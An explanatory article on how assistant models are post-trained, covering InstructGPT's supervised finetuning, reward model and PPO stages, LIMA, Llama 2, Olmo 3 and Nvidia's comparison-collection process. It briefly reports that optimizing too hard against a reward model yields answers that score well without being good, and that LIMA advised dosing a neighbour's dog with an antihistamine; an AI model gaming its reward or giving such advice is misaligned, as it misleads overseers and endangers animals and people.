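# Supervised finetuning and human comparisons: how assistant models are trained, and why judging answers is easier than writing them

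## What has to be added to a base model to make it an assistant?

Assistant models such as ChatGPT begin as *base models*. To make a base model, a developer trains a neural network on a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This stage is called *pretraining*. The developer then trains the base model further, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Practitioners call everything after pretraining *post-training*. The usual reference point for post-training is still the method OpenAI published in January 2022 for InstructGPT, a family of models made from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

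### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues whatever document it receives. If that document is a request, an answer is only one plausible continuation, and not always the most likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more instructions to write stories instead of a story. After a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 added a second question, about what one can learn from socks, then a mock-mystical answer, then a third question.

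GPT-3's response here fits its training. A web page with one writing exercise may well list others, so another exercise is a sensible prediction of what comes next. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

These examples make GPT-3 look somewhat worse than it was. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the problem, though they did not select among the outputs. In another of their examples, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code by listing four multiple-choice options, as if writing an exam, but they note that it answers the same question about half the time. Users also learned to work around this habit, for example with few-shot prompts, which put a few requests with good answers before the real request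 so that the document sets a pattern of requests followed by answers.

A stronger base model shows the same behaviour. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and scraps about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model also gives the right name, but it does not treat the line as a question to answer and then stop.

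### Two kinds of data, and what developers do with them

A *prompt* is the user's request, together with any earlier turns of the conversation. An *answer* is the text that a person or a model writes in reply. A *labeler* is a person who produces training data for the developer, usually as paid work.

A *demonstration* is an answer written or edited as an example for the model to imitate. *Supervised finetuning*, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token. A *comparison* is a labeler's judgement about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The labeler doesn't have to write anything or say how good either answer is. An *absolute rating* is a score for a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7.

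A *reward model* is trained on comparisons to give any answer a single score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

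### One prompt through the three steps of InstructGPT

One of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose an OpenAI customer had sent this prompt and it was used in every stage of training.

First, a labeler writes the story. The labeler has to infer what the user wanted, and skips the prompt if the task is very unclear. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. It collected about 13,000 prompts for this step, some from customers and some from the labelers, and finetuned GPT-3 on the resulting demonstrations. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but every document is now a request followed by a good answer. After training on enough of these documents,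 the model is likely to continue a request for a story with a story.

In the second step, the finetuned model writes between four and nine bear stories for the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI asked for rankings to speed up collection, since a ranking of four stories contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. This was a language model with 6 billion parameters, whose final layer was replaced so that it took in a prompt and an answer and returned one number. For each pair of stories, training pushed the preferred story's number above the other's. The reward model could then score bear stories that no labeler had read.

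The third step uses that ability and needs no further labels. The model writes a new bear story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the model's parameters so that higher-scoring stories become more likely. OpenAI ran this on about 31,000 customer prompts. The score only approximates what labelers would say, so training the model too hard to raise it can produce stories that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. This keeps the new stories fairly close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

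Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the third step reversed much of the decline, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on a few of the tests. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this mixed version.

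A developer can repeat the second and third steps by having labelers rank stories from the newest model and training a new reward model on their choices. Answers sampled from the model currently in training are called *on-policy*. OpenAI did little of this repetition for InstructGPT, and most of its comparisons were between answers from SFT models.

### From backflips to instructions

The second and third steps are older than assistant models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied them to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and marked which was better, that they were equal, or that they couldn't be compared. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on that function as it was updated. Contractors took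 three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent did well at some games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

In their best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. Nobody had a good way to write a reward function for a backflip, and nobody could demonstrate one with the robot's body.

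Christiano and colleagues argued for comparisons partly because people can recognise some behaviour that they cannot demonstrate, such as the backflip or the steering of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Their main motivation was that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute ratings, which they observed while doing the work but did not test. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of label replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, so it measured how well a reward model learns from each kind when the labels contain no human error. Comparisons worked clearly better on the robotics tasks, probably because true rewards there vary a lot in scale and are hard to predict. On Atari neither kind of label was consistently better.

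Christiano and colleagues also tested training without repeating steps two and three, by gathering all the comparisons at the start. The reward function then captured only part of the task. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

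Lambert names *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) as the earliest work of this kind on language models, and credits it with settling much of the vocabulary, including "reward model". It covered summarization and continuing a text in a given style. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers started with a model finetuned on summaries, showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, trained a reward model on their choices and optimized the finetuned model against it with PPO. The summaries in the pairs came from the current model, earlier or simpler models, and the dataset itself. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the resulting model's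 summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A model trained only to imitate those references would have been unlikely to beat them.

InstructGPT kept this procedure but widened the task from one kind of text to nearly anything customers typed, including requests for stories, brainstorming, questions, rewriting, and chat.

### How much better InstructGPT was than GPT-3

In 2022, labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has the same size and architecture, 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 ± 4% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt. The result that drew most attention was that labelers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter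 GPT-3.

Two features of the test could have favoured InstructGPT. First, the prompts came mostly from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT, who therefore wrote plain instructions, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change much. Second, the judges belonged to the team whose preferences had been used to train the model. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about users in general.

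InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 was also uneven in ways the preference figures don't show. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less biased. It sometimes hedged over a simple question or accepted a false premise, as when it answered the question about socks with a long reply saying there were many theories.

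Finetuning on instructions does not by itself explain the gain. OpenAI also finetuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 ± 4% of cases and to the T0 model in 79 ± 4%. Even the SFT model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, slightly outperformed both. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the types of task involved. Academic datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while more than half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

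All of this took far less computation than pretraining. Supervised finetuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is the computation done in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests on these grounds that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The half-answered code question and the success of few-shot prompts fit that reading.

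### What later recipes keep

Every recipe that Lambert reviews, up to September 2026, still includes supervised finetuning, and training on comparisons remains a standard part of post-training, through RLHF, DPO or a related method. The data have changed more than the steps. Tülu 3, from late 2024, starts with about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, then trains on about a million comparisons between on-policy answers.

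Tülu 3 also has a third stage that InstructGPT lacked, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems, so no reward model is needed. DeepSeek emphasised this stage most when training R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. It finetuned its base model on more than 100,000 worked examples, ran verifiable-reward training at large scale, and then finetuned again on about 800,000 samples, many selected from the model's own output. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow a similar plan. The reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as much computing time as the pretraining of its base model, and the share has been rising since. Lambert therefore thinks that the "unlocking" view holds for light post-training but poorly describes what the leading laboratories now do. Outsiders cannot be sure what that is, because the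 developers of the strongest models no longer publish their full recipes.

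## How are example answers written and trained on?

To make demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI first needed prompts. GPT-3's users had learned to send text for the model to continue and seldom sent plain instructions, so OpenAI paid its labelers to write prompts as well as answers.

### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write three kinds of prompt. For a *plain* prompt, the labeler made up any task, as long as the tasks were varied overall. For a *few-shot* prompt, the labeler wrote an instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, and several tweets with the right label for each. For a *user-based* prompt, the labeler wrote a request to fit a use that someone had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A different labeler first summarized the applications as vague task descriptions to keep the applicants anonymous.

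OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT on answers to these prompts and released it to customers as a beta in early 2021. Because this model followed instructions, customers sent it instructions, and OpenAI added some of these to its data. It took them only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it notified users that it might train on what they typed. It dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. It used each customer's prompts for either training or testing, not both.

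Of the prompts in the SFT training set, which labelers answered in writing, 11,295 came from labelers and 1,430 from customers. The labeler figure overstates how much people wrote, because OpenAI turned one instruction and its examples into several training items. For example, if a labeler wrote an instruction and labelled six tweets, OpenAI made six items, each with one tweet as the question and the other five as examples in the prompt.

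This probably helps explain why the demonstrations were so short. For labeler prompts, the median demonstration had 18 tokens, perhaps a dozen words, while the median prompt had 324. Three quarters of those demonstrations had 41 tokens or fewer. For customer prompts, the median demonstration had 39 tokens. The set included stories and essays, but most of the demonstrations GPT-3 learned to imitate were a line or two long.

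A model that imitates demonstrations depends on how well labelers write, and OpenAI tested their writing as part of its screening. Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for tact. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6.

### Turning a conversation into a string of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so the developer needs a fixed format, called the *chat template*, for writing a conversation as a sequence. As Lambert describes it, the template gives every message one of three roles. The *system* message comes first and holds standing instructions from the developer, such as to talk like a pirate. *User* messages come from the person, and *assistant* messages come from the model. Reserved special tokens mark where each message begins and ends.

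When a user sends a prompt, the software adds the tokens that open an assistant message. The model continues from there until it produces the token that closes the message, and the software then stops the generation.

Developers have to be careful about when they introduce these tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test in which the team put chat-formatted data into the last part of pretraining. The model then produced the special tokens when it answered benchmark questions, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 49% to zero. When the team wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46%. The model could still do the arithmetic, but the special tokens had mostly prevented the grading program from finding its answers. The team removed the template from its pretraining data and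 left the special tokens for SFT.

### The loss, token by token

For each token of the demonstration, the model receives the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the demonstration, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, as in pretraining. The *loss* is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that the demonstration actually contains. Write the whole sequence, prompt and answer together, as z₁, z₂, and so on, and the model's parameters as θ. The loss on one example is then

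$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

where mₜ is 1 if the token belongs to the answer and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Setting mₜ to 0 is called *masking*. The model still reads the prompt, but training does not push it to predict what users ask.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the demonstration is "It is Paris." This answer has five tokens, including the full stop and the end-of-message marker. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

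| Token | Probability before SFT | Loss before | Probability after SFT | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| closing marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | | **1.26** | | **0.20** |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance that the model writes exactly this answer. It rises from about 0.2% to about 37%.

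Most of the initial loss comes from two tokens, the opening word and the closing marker. A base model may well continue with another question, so it gives "It" a low probability. It also gives the closing marker a low probability, because it hasn't been trained to stop after one sentence. After "It is", the model already gives "Paris" a fairly high probability. Training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for "It" and 0.10 for "Paris". In this case SFT mainly teaches the model to answer and then stop. If the demonstration contained a fact the model hadn't learned, training would instead mainly raise the scores of the tokens stating that fact, and the model might learn to state things it has no basis for.

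Masking matters most when prompts are long. The median labeler prompt in InstructGPT's data was 18 times as long as the median answer, so without masking, most of the loss there would come from predicting the prompt. Lambert treats masking as normal practice. In multi-turn conversations, some developers count every assistant message in the loss, and others count only the last one. Developers who count only the last can still train on every assistant message by splitting the conversation into several training examples, each ending with a different assistant message.

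SFT also changes the parameters in smaller steps than pretraining does. Lambert says the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is usually a tenth to a hundredth of the pretraining rate. For OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the peak rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. The dataset is small and the base model already has most of the abilities the developer wants, so large steps would risk damaging them.

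### Why InstructGPT trained for 16 epochs

An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. Developers usually decide how many to run by watching the *validation loss*, which is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. When this loss starts to rise, the model is fitting details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones, and the usual advice is to stop training.

The validation loss of InstructGPT's SFT models began to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained them for 16 because the extra epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. OpenAI also chose the final SFT models by their reward model scores, because these scores predicted labelers' preferences better than validation loss did.

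A likely explanation is that validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to one particular wording, while a labeler judges whatever the model writes. Suppose a held-out demonstration for the question about France begins with "Paris" rather than "It". As training makes the other opening more likely, the probability the model gives to "Paris" might fall from 0.30 to 0.05. The loss on that token would rise from 1.20 to 3.00, even though the model's own answer, "It is Paris.", would be just as good as before.

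Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same result as OpenAI with different data. In *LIMA*, they finetuned a model on only 1,000 examples. As training went on, the loss on held-out answers worsened while the quality of the model's own answers, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. They trained for 15 epochs and picked a version from between the fifth and the tenth by looking at its answers to 50 prompts they had set aside.

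OpenAI trained the SFT models that it compared with InstructGPT for 16 epochs. It trained the models that went on to reinforcement learning for only two epochs of SFT, with some pretraining text mixed in, and chose their learning rates for low loss on held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. So the 16 epochs are better evidence about what works when SFT is the last step than about how to prepare a model for RLHF.

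### Llama 2 and the case for fewer examples

By 2023 developers could download millions of prompts with answers, many of them academic tasks rewritten as instructions. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began with such data for its chat model but found much of it too uniform and too poor in quality, especially for conversation. Meta set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors to produce new ones, with annotators writing both the prompt and the answer. In one, the answer is a rhyming poem to help the user remember the first ten elements. In another, the user demands a brutal, foul-mouthed roast and the answer is a polite refusal.

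Touvron and colleagues say the model improved notably with fewer but better examples, though they give no figures for this comparison. They stopped at 27,540 examples. They also found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models, so paying for human writing did not guarantee quality.

Touvron and colleagues then compared human answers with the finetuned model's answers on 180 examples and found that the model's were often competitive. This was an informal check by the team that built the model, and they don't say how often the model's answers were better. But it led them to shift money and effort to collecting comparisons. If a model already writes about as well as the annotators, it can learn little from more of their demonstrations.

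### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA, by Zhou and colleagues, proposed a strong form of the "unlocking" view, called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that training after pretraining teaches a model almost nothing except which format and style to use with users. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of demonstrations should be enough to teach this.

To test it, they finetuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model of early 2023, on 1,000 examples. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Another 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an academic collection of tasks. The researchers kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question, had a score of at least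 10, and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They also threw out answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, since an assistant wouldn't write that way.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or found no significant difference in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model the researchers had finetuned from the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

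These are good results for 1,000 examples, but the percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. Judges strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but the researchers admit that the groups had been in close contact and shared some assumptions.

Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to find out what makes a set of demonstrations good. ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Training on Stack Exchange also gave a higher score than training on wikiHow, whose answers were just as polished but whose prompts were all "how to" questions. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference. Zhou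 and colleagues concluded that variety and quality matter more than quantity. But all the examples added in the last experiment came from the same source, so it doesn't show whether adding new kinds of examples would help.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 conversations to the training set brought this down to one failure in 46 turns. Zhou and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing. The result also means that a very small training set leaves gaps, which the developer has to find and fill one at a time. Safety was another gap. With only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, LIMA gave a safe response to six of ten malicious prompts. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food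 to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for the dose.

### What happened to the small dataset

Developers kept LIMA's emphasis on quality but went back to large datasets. Lambert wrote in 2026 that small, focused sets still work well for chat, as long as the model doesn't also need harder skills such as maths or programming. Soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of around 10,000 examples, such as No Robots, gave the best results. Large sets written by models now do better on most tasks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that about a million prompts will produce an excellent starting point for the later stages of post-training, and that returns diminish quickly after that.

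This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the LIMA study measured which answers people preferred on prompts drawn from Reddit and the researchers' own interests. A model can do well on those with the right tone and the knowledge it already has. Solving a hard maths problem takes many steps, all of which have to be right. A model plausibly needs far more examples to learn to do this reliably than to adopt a tone, and current practice is consistent with that.

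Current practice doesn't cleanly test the hypothesis, however, because base models have changed too. The Olmo 3 team added plainly formatted instruction data and worked reasoning to the last part of pretraining, and found that this raised the average score on its base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. If the base model has already seen many requests followed by answers, it is hard to tell which abilities SFT adds and which were there before.

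### Answers written by models

The simplest way to get demonstrations from a model is *rejection sampling*, which means sampling several answers to a prompt and keeping the best. Touvron and colleagues used it in the later training of Llama 2. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the newest version of the 70-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model, and finetuned the 70-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring answer. They trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on answers from this larger, stronger model.

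At first, the team trained each version only on samples from the version just before it, and the third version had more trouble writing rhymes than its predecessors. When a model's samples show a skill less often, the next model can lose some of that skill, because it has only those samples to imitate. The team then kept the best samples from all earlier versions in the data and reports that this solved the problem, though again without figures.

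DeepSeek also used rejection sampling for R1's second round of SFT. About three quarters of the examples in that round were reasoning problems, and the rest were general requests. According to Lambert, the worked examples for the first round came from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek filtered them heavily.

Open recipes give more detail. The set for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, had more than twice as many demonstrations as Tülu 3's set a year earlier. The set for the 7-billion-parameter model was made up as follows.

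| Kind of prompt | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | 956,835 | 42% |
| Programming | 669,354 | 30% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 20% |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | 5,271 | under 1% |

InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, but nearly three quarters of these prompts are about maths, science and programming, where a program can often check the result.

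The Olmo 3 team took most of its prompts from existing open collections and had models write the answers. Each answer includes a *thinking trace*, the long working before the final reply. For the largest group, about 750,000 maths examples, the team reused traces that another project had generated with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. That project had sampled 16 answers per problem, so the examples cover only around 50,000 different problems. Some traces had hit the original 16,000-token limit before reaching an answer, so the team had QwQ-32B write them again with twice the limit and discarded any that were still unfinished. From another collection, the team took only answers that had already passed verification.

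Such demonstrations are far longer than anything a labeler wrote for InstructGPT. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a newer 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its thinking version was trained on 2.9 million examples with 47.6 billion tokens, and its ordinary chat version on 2.2 million examples with 3.4 billion tokens, both for two epochs. An average thinking example therefore has at least 8,000 tokens, including the prompt, and is about ten times as long as an average chat example. Paying people to write millions of answers that long would be impractical.

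SFT on this kind of data can bring a model close to its final score on some tests. After SFT alone, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 95.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the later stages of training added only half a point. On the harder AIME 2025 contest, they raised its score from 66.2% to 72.5%. *Olmo 3* describes SFT as especially useful for small models, which can efficiently learn reasoning from a stronger model's traces.

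A model trained on another model's answers also copies things the developer doesn't want. Some answers in the Olmo 3 data came from models that gave their own names when asked who they were. Before training the 32-billion-parameter version, the team removed answers in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo, along with prompts that a text model can't satisfy, such as requests to generate a photo. The team also included 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. A program can easily find a wrong name, but a factual error or a bad habit of reasoning that the stronger model repeats across thousands of answers is harder to catch, unless the task has a result that can be checked.

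Models can also write prompts. In *ALMA* (2024), researchers started with 5,000 prompts. They showed a base model three to five of them at a time and had it write another similar one, repeating this until they had 100 million different prompts. Most were variations on common requests, so to avoid training repeatedly on the same few kinds, the researchers grouped the prompts by similarity into a million clusters and took at most one prompt from each cluster in each round of training.

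## How is a comparison between two answers collected?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected comparisons for 40,476 pairs of answers. Nvidia published the collection for anyone to use, including commercially.

### One task from start to finish

Nvidia took its prompts from two public collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat has a million from up to April 2024. Nvidia sampled from ShareGPT by language and from WildChat by topic and difficulty, to keep the most common kinds of request from dominating the sample.

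Many of these prompts come from the middle of a conversation. Nvidia didn't want any text written by ChatGPT in its data, probably because OpenAI's terms of use can restrict how others use that text. So it kept the user's messages and had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. As a result, the user can end up responding to something the assistant no longer says. In its guidelines, Nvidia asks labelers to judge the final answer anyway, by how well it handles the odd conversation.

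Labelers also skip many prompts. The guidelines exclude requests for medical, legal or financial advice, requests for unsafe content, questions about the assistant itself, and anything that needs an answer longer than 2,000 words. These rules spare labelers some difficult judgements, but a reward model trained only on these comparisons learns little about how to handle such requests.

Two different models then answer the prompt. Nvidia used 17 models that were popular in August 2024, ranging from a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters to Nvidia's own Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. In an example from the guidelines, the prompt asks who won the men's European football championship in 2024. The first answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The second has the right date and city but names England.

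The labeler may search the web to check these facts, but may not use a language model. Under the guidelines, the labeler scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including overall helpfulness, and then chooses which answer is better and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The labeler can't choose a tie, but can mark that neither answer is valid. The labeler also explains the choice in 10 to 50 words.

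Under the guidelines, the strength of the choice depends on the gap between the two helpfulness scores. The higher-scoring answer is "slightly better" if the gap is at most one point, "better" if it is one to two points, and "much better" if it is two or more. In the football example, the first answer is better under the guidelines even though it contains more mistakes, because it gets right what the user mainly wanted to know.

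Labelers may favour whichever answer they see first, so a developer should avoid always showing the same model's answers first. When Touvron and colleagues had people compare finished Llama 2 models with rival models, they assigned the labels A and B at random. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia checked whether the preferences in their finished data were skewed towards either position. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the average choice was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Programming tasks had the largest skew, averaging −0.128, slightly towards the first answer. Wang and colleagues note that a small skew could come from the labelers or from some models having appeared more often in one position.

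Finally, Nvidia checks whether labelers agree by having three to five of them judge each pair independently. It discards the pair if any of them says that neither answer is valid. Otherwise it keeps the three scores closest to each other. If these differ by more than two points, Nvidia discards the pair. If not, it rounds their average to a whole number. The scores in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

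| Labelers' scores | Scores kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2, 1, 3 | −3, −2, −2 | −2, the first answer is better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0, a tie |
| −2, 1, 2 | none | pair discarded |
| −2, −2, "neither is valid" | none | pair discarded |

The scale has no zero, so a tie can only come from averaging. Under this rule, that happens only when all three labelers choose "slightly better" but disagree about which answer is better. Nvidia published the ties but did not train its own reward models on them.

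Wang and colleagues discard pairs with large disagreements because these suggest that the task was too subjective or that some labelers missed something important. This rule removes careless choices, but it also removes cases where careful people want different things. In the first row of the table, two of the five labelers preferred the other answer, and the rule removes their choices. The published data therefore shows more agreement than there was among the labelers.

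### Specialist labelers for specialist prompts

Earlier open collections mostly covered general requests in English, and a careful reader can judge answers to these without special training. Nvidia also wanted harder prompts and divided the work among different pools of labelers.

| Part | Pairs | Source of prompts | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | From Scale AI |
| Science, technology and maths | 4,918 | WildChat | From Scale AI, with a relevant degree |
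| Programming | 8,857 | ShareGPT | From Scale AI, with experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | From Translated, fluent in the language |

The programming part covers 14 programming languages, most often Python, and the multilingual part covers 13 natural languages, most often Chinese. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. At least three people judged each pair, so the collection includes more than 121,000 individual judgements.

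The same labour can also reasonably go into a larger dataset with less checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic took roughly this approach. Its researchers hoped that individuals' errors would average out across a large and varied set of choices, making it about as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

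Anthropic screened its labelers by reading samples of what they wrote to the model rather than by checking their choices, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. About 20 prolific workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk had produced roughly 80% of the early data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. This was easier than checking choices, but it tested judgment only indirectly. For example, labelers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, which their own writing would not have revealed.

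### Rankings, pairs and live conversations

The best-documented collections differ in where the prompt comes from, how many answers the labeler sees, and what the labeler records.

| Collection | Who writes the prompt | Answers shown | What the labeler records | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly customers | 4 to 9 | A rating and yes/no fields for each answer, then a ranking | Encouraged |
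| Anthropic (2022) | The labeler, in a live chat | 2 at each turn | A choice and its strength | None in the data |
| Llama 2 (2023) | The labeler | 2 | A choice with one of four strengths | None, but the weakest strength includes "unsure" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | ChatGPT users | 2 | Ratings, a choice with one of three strengths, and a reason | Only through averaging |

InstructGPT's labelers first went through the answers one at a time, giving each an overall rating from 1 to 7 and filling in yes/no fields, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers, with ties where two seemed about equally good. Ouyang and colleagues say that ranking made comparisons faster to collect, but they don't explain why labelers rated the answers first. One likely benefit is that a labeler with nine answers to rank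 has at least looked at all of them beforehand.

Ranking produces many comparisons from few prompts. For OpenAI's 33,207 reward-model training prompts, the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, ignoring ties, depending on how many answers each prompt had. But pairs from the same ranking overlap. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so if a labeler misreads one answer, up to eight comparisons can be wrong. The overlap also means that 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 pairs about different requests. OpenAI had to adjust how it trained the reward model to account for this.

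For Llama 2, Meta instead showed labelers only two answers at a time, mainly to get the widest possible variety of prompts. With a fixed amount of labeling, ranking more answers per prompt gives more detail about each prompt but covers fewer prompts. Meta had the labelers write the prompts themselves, asking for fairly simple ones at first and then for harder ones that would teach the model new skills.

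The two answers should also differ, because a choice between nearly identical answers provides little information. Meta took the two answers from different variants of its model and varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At a higher temperature, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, so two samples tend to differ more.

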